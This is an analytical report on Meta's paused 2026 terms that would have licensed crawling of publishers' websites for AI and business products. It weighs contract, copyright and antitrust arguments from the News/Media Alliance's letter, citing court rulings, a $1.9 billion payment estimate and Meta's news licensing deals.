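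The clause would have given Meta permission to crawl publishers' sites, but the sentence that authorises crawling does not oblige a publisher to let Meta in. A newspaper could still block requests from Meta's IP addresses, limit how many articles one account may open, or require a payment card at registration. Blocking all of Meta's addresses would also stop link previews, so the paper would need to exempt FacebookExternalHit. Requiring a payment card would turn away some of the real readers the paper uses Facebook to find.

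## Whether continued use of Facebook counts as consent

Under Section 7, continued use counts as acceptance, so a newspaper could have become bound by the revised terms without clicking anything. The News/Media Alliance had refused consent in advance on behalf of its members. If the terms had taken effect and the members had stayed on Facebook, a US court might have had to decide whether their continued use bound them despite that refusal.

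### How Section 7 works

Meta's terms already treated continued use as consent before the 2026 revision. *Policy updates binding on continued use* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the same rule from the Commercial Terms of March 2024. Under that rule, a business that keeps using Meta's products commercially "after any notice of an update" agrees to the update. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 284 of 343 platforms. A second ConductAtlas record (2026) shows that the 2024 contract also required objectors to stop all business use. Publishers had therefore already accepted this way of changing their contract.

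Suppose the editor of the local newspaper reads Meta's notice, dislikes the crawl clause, and on 31 October posts a story to the paper's Facebook page. On Meta's reading, she accepts the clause for the paper's whole website by posting. To refuse, she would have had to stop posting, advertising and answering readers through the page. Under Section 7, she could not reject the crawl clause and keep the rest of the contract.

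It is less clear how much warning Meta owed her. In its general Terms of Service, which apply to everyone with an account, Meta promises at least 30 days' notice of changes, according to ConductAtlas. The acceptance clause in the Commercial Terms refers to "any notice" but gives no period, and ConductAtlas records that the Commercial Terms prevail where the two documents conflict over business use. The editor could argue that the 30 days still apply because the Commercial Terms set no period that conflicts with them. Nieman Lab's first report appeared only 15 days before the start date, although Meta may have notified some businesses earlier.

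### What courts require of a changed contract

Meta's Facebook and Instagram terms specify California law. When a company changes its terms, courts there ask whether the customer knew of the change. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from a company whose business Talk America later acquired. Talk America posted a new contract on its website, with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, and did not tell him. He kept using the service for four years. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the new terms did not bind him. The court reasoned that a person cannot accept an offer he does not know about, and that Douglas had no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

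The decision would do little to help the Alliance. Coffey's letter cited the revised terms by section number, so the Alliance could not claim it was unaware of them, and any member that had read the letter would struggle to claim that. The decision might help a small weekly newspaper outside the Alliance that never opened Meta's notice.

The duty of good faith gives publishers a stronger argument. In 1992 Bank of America enclosed a leaflet with customers' statements saying that disputes would now go to arbitration or a similar private process. The bank's account agreements allowed it to change their terms after giving notice. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court held that the bank could not use this power to add an entirely new kind of term, on a subject that the original contract had not addressed and that customers had no reason to expect.

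A newspaper could say the same of the crawl clause. It opened a Facebook page under terms about what it did on Facebook, and Meta then claimed permission to crawl the newspaper's own website. Meta would answer that *Badie* concerned the right to a jury trial, which courts protect with special care. It could also point out that publishers who buy advertisements had already accepted crawling under the Self-Serve Ad Terms, so the subject was hardly new to them. The argument from *Badie* is therefore strongest for a newspaper that has never bought an ad.

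California courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. They require some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it provides. Meta drafts its terms alone and offers them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, which helps to show the first kind of unfairness. To show the second, the local newspaper could point out that it would be licensing its whole archive and forty new stories a week, without payment or an end date, in return for a page that Meta gives to anyone. Meta would reply that the page and its audience are compensation. Judges are less willing to strike down a term for a company than for a consumer, but the newspaper would probably have a better chance than a national publisher with its own lawyers. Matt Topic's uncertainty about whether a court would enforce the clause therefore seems fair.

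### Refusing the terms and staying

Coffey's notice assumes that a publisher can announce its refusal and keep using Facebook. The best-known decision on that point, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), goes against her. Register.com, which registers internet domain names, ran a public lookup service and attached conditions to every answer, including a ban on using the data for mass marketing. Verio, a web services company, sent automated queries every day to find new customers. It argued that it had never agreed to the conditions because they arrived only after the data. A federal appeals court in New York held that a company that knew the conditions could not keep returning for the data while rejecting them. The court compared Verio to a visitor who takes apples from a roadside stand every day, knows the price from the sign, and declines to pay it.

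A publisher that reads Section 7 and then posts to Facebook on 31 October looks much like that visitor. The comparison is imperfect, because Register.com's conditions governed the data Verio took, while Meta's crawl clause concerned the publisher's own property. But that difference matters more to whether the bargain is fair, the issue in *Badie*, than to whether the publisher agreed to it.

The publisher could argue that Meta accepted its conditions by keeping the page running after receiving the refusal, so the old contract continued. Courts sometimes infer consent from a company's conduct in this way. The obstacle is again the 2024 contract, in which the publisher had agreed that continued use would count as acceptance. Meta could also end the argument by closing the page, since contract law rarely obliges a company to serve a customer who rejects its terms. Losing the page would harm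 many publishers more than the clause would.

Another difficulty is that the refusal came from a trade association, which cannot make or reject contracts for its members merely because they have joined it. It needs authority from each of them, given beforehand or through later approval. Coffey wrote on behalf of the Alliance and did not mention any such authority. If the local newspaper kept posting, Meta could argue that the paper's own conduct mattered more than a letter from its trade association. A publisher that wanted its refusal on record would do better to send its own notice, listing its accounts and websites.

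Publishers that agree to reject a company's terms can face an antitrust claim because they are competitors. The Alliance has lobbied Congress for an exemption that would let publishers bargain jointly with large platforms.

### *Meta v. Bright Data*

A federal judge in California has considered a notice much like Coffey's, in a case where Meta was the company objecting to scraping. The Israeli company Bright Data collects information from websites and sells it. One of its datasets held 615 million Instagram records and was priced at $860,000. Bright Data also advertised through its own Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta told it to stop scraping in November 2022. Bright Data replied in December that it had closed its accounts and "affirmatively rejects and has not consented to" Meta's terms. Meta sued for breach of contract the following month.

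In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. He wrote in a footnote that no theory of contract lets a party cancel an existing agreement retroactively. If Bright Data's notice rejecting the terms had any effect, it applied only from then on. Coffey wrote before the revised terms were due to start, so she was not trying to undo an agreement to the crawl clause. But Bright Data had also closed its accounts, while the Alliance's members planned to keep theirs.

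Chen decided the case on what Meta's terms covered. They governed a person's "use" of Facebook and Instagram, which he read to mean what an account holder does while logged in. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had logged in to scrape, so the terms did not apply to its collection of public pages, even while Bright Data held accounts. Chen resolved the remaining ambiguity against Meta because it had drafted the terms. Meta did not dispute that they were a contract of adhesion, a standardised contract that the weaker party can only accept or reject.

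Coffey argued that members' presence on Meta's platforms "does not and cannot grant" Meta rights over their websites. Chen's ruling gives her some support. He called Bright Data's accounts incidental to its scraping and would not let an advertising account control what the company did elsewhere. A newspaper could similarly argue that its Facebook page is separate from its website.

Chen's ruling gives only limited support, though, because he was interpreting a vague word. The crawl clause names websites "associated with your products or services", which leaves much less to interpret. Chen also observed that Meta's 2009 terms had explicitly covered visitors without accounts, which showed that Meta knew how to write a broad clause. As a reading of unclear terms, his ruling supports "does not" but not "cannot", since two parties may agree in one contract about something that happens outside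 it. Because it is a trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts.

The ruling also creates a problem for publishers' own contracts. Chen reasoned that people who visit a site without seeing its terms cannot be bound by them. Many newspapers ban scraping in terms of use linked at the bottom of the page, and a crawler visits without agreeing to anything. To hold Meta to that ban, a publisher would have to argue that Meta knew the terms and kept visiting the site. Meta would use the same argument, from *Verio*, to hold the publisher to Section 7.

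A publisher that left Facebook after the revised terms took effect could not be sure that Meta would have to discard what it had already collected. Chen thought some parts of Facebook's terms naturally outlast an account, such as users' licences to Meta for their content, although he was not considering a licence to crawl websites.

### Why a licence matters in copyright

If Section 7 did bind a publisher, the main effect would be on copyright. Copying a whole article normally infringes copyright unless the copier has permission or a defence such as fair use. The defendant has to prove fair use, and the outcome is hard to predict because courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. With a licence, Meta would not need to prove fair use. It would have to show that the publisher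 had granted permission, and the dispute would then be about whether that permission covered Meta's use, for instance whether a writing tool was an "advertising and business product".

In US law, an exclusive copyright licence has to be in writing, but a non-exclusive one can arise from conduct. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, posted 51 of his works on his website and then sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. He had known that a line of code would tell Google not to show them and had chosen to leave it out. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence.

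Coffey's notice is more useful in copyright law than in contract law. Without a binding crawl clause, Meta might argue that publishers silently agreed to crawling by leaving their sites open to its crawlers. An express refusal or a robots.txt rule makes that argument difficult. The notice could also help a publisher show that later infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work registered in time. These benefits apply whether or not Meta revives its revised terms.

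### The rulings on AI training

The value of a licence to Meta depends on how it would fare in court without one, and US courts have disagreed about that. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

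Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over the use of their books to train Llama. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books, and the authors had offered almost no evidence that Llama harmed their sales. But he thought fair use would often be defeated by an argument they had barely made, that a model can flood the market with competing works. His ruling applied only to those thirteen authors and did not declare Meta's training lawful in general.

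The decision that favours publishers concerns a much simpler system. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, was building a search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, taking many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. The Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a highly similar purpose.

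The Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use.

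But Ross's software returned passages from existing court opinions rather than writing its own text, and the judges stressed that it was not generative AI. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that the case also differs from the lawsuits against Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic because headnotes involve relatively little creativity and Ross competed more directly with the company it had copied. News reporting is usually more creative than a headnote, which helps publishers. Whether Meta competes with them depends on the product. An assistant that answers questions about last night's school board meeting might take readers from a newspaper, while a tool that writes advertisements for plumbers does not.

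Coffey's warning about the licensing market depends partly on whether lost licence fees count as harm, and judges disagree about that. Bibas held that harm to a potential market for AI training data could count against Ross. Chhabria said authors were not entitled to that market, because every fair use deprives the owner of a possible fee. If Chhabria's view prevails, publishers would have to prove some other harm, such as lost readers.

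### Whether asking for permission concedes that it is needed

In *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026), a press release issued by her association, AAP, on 28 October, Maria Pallante argued that Meta had conceded a need for permission. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to use Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and released it even though the song's publisher refused. The Court declined to hold the request against them, saying that they might have made it in good faith to avoid a lawsuit, and that fair use requires no permission. Meta could make the same argument about the crawl clause, particularly while the rulings on AI training conflict.

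Pallante's second complaint, which does not depend on any admission, is that Meta was "compelling such consent" from any commercial user who connects to its platforms. 2 Live Crew asked for permission, was refused, used the work anyway, and defended that use in court. Under Section 7, Meta would have treated a publisher that refused permission but kept posting as having consented.

### The letter's closing claim

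Coffey's closing claim, that nobody may lawfully access or use members' content for AI without express written permission, is wrong as a statement of current US law. Meta won *Kadrey* without any licence from the authors. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes *ASTM v. UpCodes*, in which the Third Circuit found in April 2026 that a company had probably made fair use of copyrighted building standards although it had copied them word for word. The case shows that even complete copying does not rule out fair use, though it was not about AI training.

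Coffey's use of the word "access" is harder to defend. Chen held that bypassing a bot-blocking test on an otherwise public page is different from bypassing a password. If a newspaper publishes a story without requiring a login, a program that only reads it does not obviously break any law, though copying the story may. This part of Coffey's claim would have been stronger if she had limited it to registration walls and paywalls.

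Copyright also protects the wording of a story but not the facts in it. If the local paper reports that the school board voted five to two to close a school, Meta AI can repeat the result without the paper's permission. But Meta may have copied the whole article to produce that answer, and the paper's claim would be over that copying.

Coffey could have written that many AI uses of journalism without permission are probably unlawful. Chhabria came close to saying this about training in general in his ruling for Meta. He expected that developers would often need to pay copyright owners, because a model trained on their work can produce large amounts of competing material. To use his reasoning, the local newspaper would need evidence that it had lost readers or subscribers because of Meta AI's answers, and a small paper would find that evidence hard to collect.

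## The letter's argument about market power and payment

In the News/Media Alliance's letter, Coffey also argued that publishers depend too heavily on Meta's platforms to leave, so they would have to accept the crawl clause. Meta would then get their journalism free and could use it to build competing products. Coffey argued that this would weaken the market for licences and reduce publishers' income, so they would produce less reporting. The evidence is strongest for local publishers' dependence on Meta and weakest for the predicted decline in reporting.

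### Whether publishers could leave

Coffey gave no figure for the share of publishers' readers who arrive through Facebook, which would indicate what publishers would lose by leaving. Three years earlier, Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Paying for News* that publishers had seen fewer visits from Facebook and Google over the previous year.

The best evidence on dependence comes from Canada, which passed the Online News Act in June 2023. The act requires large platforms to negotiate payments with news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and completed the block by 9 August.

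The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) measured the effect by comparing Canadian news outlets' posts on five social networks from 26 May to 19 June 2023 with their posts from the same dates in 2024. Researchers identified the outlets' accounts by hand. Their main measure was engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares.

Engagement on Facebook and Instagram fell by 85 percent. The outlets gained 600,000 engagements a month on YouTube, TikTok and X, but this replaced only about 7 percent of what they had lost, leaving a net loss of 8.2 million. Of 770 outlets active in June 2023, 215 were no longer posting on any of the five networks a year later. All but three of the 215 were local.

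*When journalism is turned off* (2024), an earlier study by the Observatory, found a similar pattern. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that national outlets in the study lost about 64 percent of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85 percent. This supports Coffey's claim that local publishers are the least able to leave.

The Observatory had no comparison group of unblocked outlets, so some of the 215 may have closed or given up on social media for other reasons. Engagement also does not measure visits to a newspaper's website, and a paper that stops posting may still be publishing. But the loss on Meta's own platforms was so large and sudden that the block must have been the main cause.

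Unlike the Canadian outlets, a US publisher that quit Facebook over a contract would keep some of its audience there, because readers could still share its stories. But its competitors would stay and could take the rest. In Canada, no outlet lost ground to a rival that Meta still allowed on the platform.

Leaving would therefore seriously hurt many local papers, and Coffey had good reason to say that they could not realistically decline the terms. Her phrase "under duress" is a stronger claim, because duress in contract law usually involves a wrongful threat, and a company that offers a free service on new terms is normally within its rights. A publisher that accepted the terms could also have blocked some of Meta's crawlers, so accepting the terms would not automatically have given Meta every article.

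Meta seems to have lost much less than the publishers did. The Observatory found that Canadians kept using Facebook and Instagram much as before. In its July 2024 survey of 1,463 adults, 86 percent used at least one of the two every month, and only 22 percent knew that Meta had blocked news. At least in the short run, Canadian publishers needed Meta more than Meta needed them. That supports Coffey's argument about bargaining power but counts against her claim about what Meta owes.

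### What US antitrust law requires

Coffey wrote that Meta's conduct "is an exercise of market power and is anticompetitive". Economists say a company has market power when it can dictate the terms on which it deals with others. Many companies have some market power, and US law does not forbid having it. Calling the conduct anticompetitive is a more serious accusation, and Coffey cited no antitrust ruling or complaint to support it.

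The main US law on monopolies is Section 2 of the Sherman Act. A plaintiff must prove that a company holds monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept it by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. Monopoly power is the ability to profitably charge well above the competitive price. Plaintiffs occasionally prove this directly from prices, but they usually show that the company has a dominant share of a market that is hard to enter.

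Meta won the most important recent case on its market power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, sued in 2020, claiming that Meta had preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking" (apps for keeping up with friends) by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. After a trial of more than six weeks, Chief Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that Meta held no monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives his reasons.

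The FTC wanted to compare Meta only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Boasberg found that the apps had changed too much for that comparison. Americans now spend 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' content. They spend most of the rest on short videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. Once Boasberg included those two companies, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market.

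Boasberg thought YouTube's place in the market was debatable, so he also calculated Meta's share without it. That came to 54 percent, which was still too low. He cited another court's observation that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 percent of its market.

The FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026. Meta filed its response in August, and MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes the company's argument that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what users see in Facebook's feed. The appeal was still pending in October, and the agency was urging the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*.

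Boasberg's ruling does not settle Coffey's claim, because it concerned competition for users' time, while her claim is about Meta's dealings with publishers. Users can easily switch from Facebook to TikTok, but a local newspaper that has spent ten years building a Facebook following cannot move it there. The Canadian outlets' failure to replace their lost engagement also suggests that, for publishers, other social networks are poor substitutes for Facebook. A court might therefore find that Meta has a larger share of a market for reaching news readers than of users' time.

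But a publisher would have to prove that such a market exists. Meta would argue that the market should include Google Search, Apple News, email newsletters and anything else that brings readers to a newspaper. The Observatory's study covered only social networks, so it would not help a publisher rebut this argument.

Publishers might do better with direct evidence of market power. A Facebook page is free, but the revised terms would have required publishers to let Meta crawl their websites, a form of payment in kind. If publishers accepted the terms only because they could not leave, they could argue that Meta had raised its price above the competitive level. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) reports that Facebook users asked an appeals court in June 2026 to revive a lawsuit with a related argument, claiming that Meta's monopoly let it take their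 personal data without paying.

The argument has a practical weakness because Meta paused the terms before anyone had given up content under them. Publishers would also have to show that the crawl clause helped Meta gain or keep a monopoly. Free journalism might give Meta an advantage over AI companies that pay for it, but Coffey did not identify a market in which the clause would have shut out rivals. "Market power" describes Meta's economic relationship with a local newspaper reasonably well, but she did much less to support the legal accusation.

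### The $1.9 billion estimate

Coffey wrote that, "by one estimate, Meta already owes U.S. publishers nearly $2 billion a year". The estimate of $1.9 billion comes from Holder and colleagues, who calculated what Facebook and Google would owe if Congress passed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain collectively. The bill was not law when they wrote, and Coffey did not mention that the estimate depended on its passage. The figure is Holder and colleagues' view of a fair price, and no court or statute has made it a debt.

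The estimate also concerns headlines and snippets on Facebook. It does not cover crawling or AI, as Coffey acknowledged in a footnote.

Holder and colleagues started with Meta's 2022 advertising revenue from users in the United States and Canada, about $53 billion. They credited 59 percent of it to Facebook and 94 percent of that to the United States, which leaves $29.4 billion. They then estimated that Facebook's users spend 13.2 percent of their time there on news:

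$53 billion × 0.59 × 0.94 × 0.132 = $3.9 billion

Half of that is $1.9 billion. A footnote in the paper gives the product as $4.5 billion, which is wrong for these inputs. It would be right if Facebook's share were 68 percent, a figure that appears elsewhere in the paper, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The mistake does not affect the result.

The 13.2 percent comes from survey answers that the economist Hunt Allcott and his co-authors collected for a 2020 study. Suppose a respondent follows the news for 60 minutes a day, gets a tenth of it through Facebook, and spends 45 minutes a day on Facebook. She spends 6 of those 45 minutes on news, or about 13 percent.

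Holder and colleagues also mention a figure of about 20 percent, which they get by using Facebook's own figure for the time people spend on it, and a study of 30,000 Canadian posts in which news drew 5.3 percent of interactions. Meta said in 2024 that news makes up less than 3 percent of what people worldwide see in their Facebook feeds. These figures measure different things, but putting each into the same calculation shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

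| Share of Facebook credited to news | Publishers get 50% | Publishers get 40% | Publishers get 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (using Facebook's figure for time spent) | $2.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 13.2% (the authors' choice) | $1.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5.3% (interactions in Canada) | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3% (Meta's upper limit for the feed) | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |

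The true share has probably fallen since the survey. Boasberg found that Americans now spend most of their time on Facebook watching videos. Some of those videos are news, but the feed is now very different from the one Allcott's respondents described.

A more basic problem is that the calculation credits news with all the advertising revenue Meta earns while people look at it. Meta would lose that much only if users spent all of that time away from Facebook once the news disappeared. If they spent nine-tenths of it on other Facebook posts with the same number of advertisements, Meta would lose about $390 million, half of which is about $190 million.

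*Paying for News* rejects this possibility, calling news a "must-have" that Facebook could not drop without substantial losses. Meta says news is not essential to its business. The paper cites a 2023 report, funded by Meta, which argues that other content can replace news on Facebook and that Meta has no market power over publishers. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, partly funded the work of two of the paper's four authors.

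The Canadian evidence favours Meta on this point, since people kept using Facebook without news links. But it is an imperfect test because some news remained on the platforms. The Media Ecosystem Observatory found that 36 percent of Canadian users still came across news on Facebook or Instagram, often as screenshots of articles. In the political groups it followed, screenshots drew as much engagement as links had before the block. Meta may also have been willing to lose some revenue in Canada to discourage other countries from passing similar laws.

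The equal split raises a further difficulty. Holder and colleagues take it from bargaining theory, in which two parties divide the value they create together. If Meta gains M from having news on Facebook and publishers gain P from being there, each side should end up with (M + P)/2. Meta already has M, so it should pay publishers the difference, (M − P)/2.

The $1.9 billion is M/2, with P set at zero. The paper accepts that the payment should be net of what publishers already gain from Facebook, but no reliable US figure was available to subtract. If publishers gain $1 billion a year from the readers Facebook sends them, Meta's payment falls to $1.4 billion, and if they gain as much as Meta does, it falls to zero.

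Coffey's claim that publishers cannot leave Facebook therefore depends on P, the value they get from it, being large, while her claim that Meta owes them nearly $2 billion depends on P being small. Both claims can be true, because $20,000 a year from Facebook readers might keep a weekly newspaper open while adding almost nothing to a national total. But the more publishers depend on Facebook, the less Meta would owe them under a fair split of the joint value.

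Rod Sims, the former competition regulator behind Australia's law on platform payments, called the approach behind the *Paying for News* estimate "logical", Press Gazette reported. Two of the paper's authors acknowledged some criticism in Poynter (2024). The paper is a serious attempt to value something that only Meta has the data to measure, but Coffey used its figure as if it were much more certain than it is.

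### Meta's paid licences

Meta already pays some publishers to use their journalism in AI, and its first such deal was with Reuters. *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) reported that Meta's chatbot would use the agency's news to answer questions about current events.

Many more deals followed from late 2025. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta signed seven multi-year agreements in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a three-year deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year. In July, Newsmax signed a deal that lets Meta use Newsmax's archive and current stories to train AI-powered search and discovery tools, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026).

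The agreement with the magazine publisher Condé Nast became public on 30 November. Condé Nast's former chief executive had told staff about it before he left in early November.

Of these deals, only News Corp's has a reported price. People Inc. described its agreement as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee, and said that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of licensing and other revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It did not say how much of that came from Meta.

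These deals help Coffey's case by showing that journalism has a market price and that Meta has been willing to pay it, so a free licence would have been worth money. They also show that Meta wants the material for products similar to those the crawl clause covered. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that Condé Nast's writing about products could support Meta's AI features for shopping. Meta could plausibly have called a shopping feature one of its "advertising and business products", in which case the revised terms might have let it use one magazine's material for free while paying another for the same kind of material.

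The deals also weaken the letter's argument, because Meta kept buying licences. If Meta had expected the crawl clause to replace them, it would have had little reason to commit up to $150 million to News Corp seven months before the revised terms were due to start. A paid licence can give Meta things the clause did not offer, such as the publisher's cooperation and a clear right to use articles in its general assistant. The Condé Nast deal is weaker evidence, since its signing date is not public and Meta may have agreed to it before the dispute.

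Large publishers have signed most of the known deals, so the "robust licensing market" in Coffey's letter may not extend to a local newspaper. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, wrote on 27 October that the big AI agreements seemed to be slowing, and warned publishers still waiting for one that "the line may have stopped moving". The Condé Nast news a month later shows that Meta had not stopped making deals altogether, but it gives little reason to think smaller publishers will be next.

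### Competing products, lost licences and less reporting

Publishers would compete for readers mainly with products such as Meta AI and Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Davies reports that people in every country where Muse launches ask it about local news, sports and politics. But after the edit of 16 October, the crawl clause probably doesn't cover such assistants.

The edited terms clearly covered products that compete for advertisers. Suppose Meta uses local journalism to improve a tool that writes and places advertisements, and a plumber who advertised weekly in the local newspaper moves his budget to Facebook. But one newspaper's articles would probably improve the tool very little, and the plumber might have moved anyway.

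The clause could have reduced publishers' licensing income even if Meta never stopped paying. Coffey complained that Meta had not confirmed that the revised terms would not affect existing agreements. A publisher such as News Corp would presumably rely on its negotiated contract until it came up for renewal, around 2029. Meta could then point out that it already had a free licence for some uses. If a full licence were worth $50 million a year to Meta and the free one gave it $20 million of that value, Meta would have no reason to pay more than $30 million for the rest.

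Publishers would keep some bargaining power because news loses value quickly. Meta could copy an archive once and keep it, but it would need continued access to new reporting to answer questions about last night's council meeting. A publisher that closed its Facebook account might end Meta's permission to collect new stories, even if it could not recover the old ones. Coffey's warning that the harm would be practically impossible to undo therefore applies more to archives than to future reporting.

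Her last step, that lower income leads to less reporting, has some support from Australia, which passed a law in 2021 to make Google and Facebook pay for news. Holder and colleagues put the payments at about AU$200 million a year and report that publishers created hundreds of jobs, including 50 for journalists at the Guardian's Australian division. If publishers hire reporters with new platform money, they could cut reporting jobs when they lose such money.

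But the Australian publishers had received that money. The local newspaper with the school board report has no AI licence with Meta, so the crawl clause would not have reduced its current licensing income. The clause would have reduced the newspaper's chance of selling a licence later, but nobody has shown that Meta was likely to offer it one.

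## What led Meta to delay the terms and promise consultation

Meta moved the start date on 23 October, promised a consultation on 28 October and paused the terms on 5 November. Until the pause, it could have started them on 20 November without breaking its promise. Publishers' groups, regulators, courts and politicians in several countries were pressing Meta during the same two weeks, and some had begun before Coffey wrote to Zuckerberg.

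### The move to 20 November

A Meta spokesperson announced the first delay in an email to Reuters. Rijo reported that Meta wanted more time "to explain to our partners and stakeholders what's changing and what's not". Meta committed to three more weeks under the existing contracts and to explaining the new ones, but it did not offer to change any wording. *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites Nieman Lab's finding that on 23 October only the date had changed.

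In explaining the delay, Meta implied that publishers had misunderstood the terms. The spokesperson said Meta would explain how it uses crawlers and make clear that site owners could still use robots.txt. But publishers objected to the contract itself. Matt Topic, one of the lawyers Nieman Lab had consulted, said publishers "don't need more PR statements or explanations". Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, told Reuters that keeping a business page "should not confer general rights over a publisher's website and archive".

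The delay may also have helped Meta in court. Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer and professor, suggested the delay could affect how judges assess urgency. A publisher asking a court to block a contract before trial has to explain why it cannot wait, which is harder when the contract starts in four weeks rather than one.

### The pledge of 28 October

Stone wrote on X that Meta had heard publishers' feedback and did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation" involving trade groups and leading figures in the industry. This described Meta's intention that day, which the company could change without breaking its word. It would have been a promise if Stone had written "will not". US courts sometimes enforce a promise that others have relied on, but they look for a clear promise, and a statement about plans probably wouldn't qualify.

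Stone did not explain what he meant by a "full" consultation. He also did not say that Meta would rewrite the terms afterwards or wait for publishers to agree to them.

Stone was even more cautious about the start date. Tameez quotes him as expecting that the consultation "could extend beyond November 20, in which case we'd delay implementation". Any further delay therefore depended on the talks continuing past that date. If Meta had finished them on 18 November, it could have introduced the terms unchanged on 20 November without contradicting Stone's post.

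Journalists disagreed about what Meta had announced. Reuters reported an indefinite delay in *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns* (2026), while Bell wrote in a headline for the technology site Engadget that Meta "weighs delaying" the terms. Bell's version is closer to Meta's statement. Reuters quoted one more sentence from Meta, "Until then our existing terms remain in place", but "then" could mean either 20 November or the end of the consultation. A week later, Reuters turned out to be right about the outcome.

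### Whether Meta answered the Alliance

There is no public sign that Meta answered the Alliance directly by 26 October, though it may have written to Coffey privately. According to Abu-Fadel's summary of Digiday's reporting, published that day, Coffey was still considering what to do if Zuckerberg did not reply, and Meta had not responded to Digiday.

The delay of 23 October was public and came before Coffey's deadline, so Meta could call it a response of a kind. But Meta gave the news to Reuters, and its published statement offered to explain the terms, which Coffey had asked it to withdraw. Stone's post came closer to what she wanted, because she had also asked for talks.

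### The pause of 5 November

In a note to businesses on 5 November, Meta wrote that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". This was the first time Meta had ruled out that date unconditionally.

Meta promised "a further update when we have more to share". It did not say how much notice it would give before starting a new version, or whether that version would include the crawl clause. It also took down the preview, which left publishers without an official draft to comment on. They could still work from copies but could not know which parts Meta intended to keep.

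### Other pressure on Meta

European groups had started objecting within days of Nieman Lab's first report. One of them, the Movement for an Open Web, represents publishers and digital advertisers. It complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms*, the group asked both for interim measures, which are temporary orders that stop a company's conduct during an investigation. Tim Cowen, its co-founder, said businesses would be signing away rights to their content "with no means of opting out".

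The table lists these and other events in chronological order. Where the date of a letter or complaint is not public, the table gives the date of the first press report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 18 October | The European Publishers Council raises concerns |
| 21 October | Nieman Lab reports that UK politicians and German publishers want regulators to pause the terms |
| 21 October | The CMA meets Meta to discuss the terms |
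| 22 October | Reuters reports the Movement for an Open Web's complaints |
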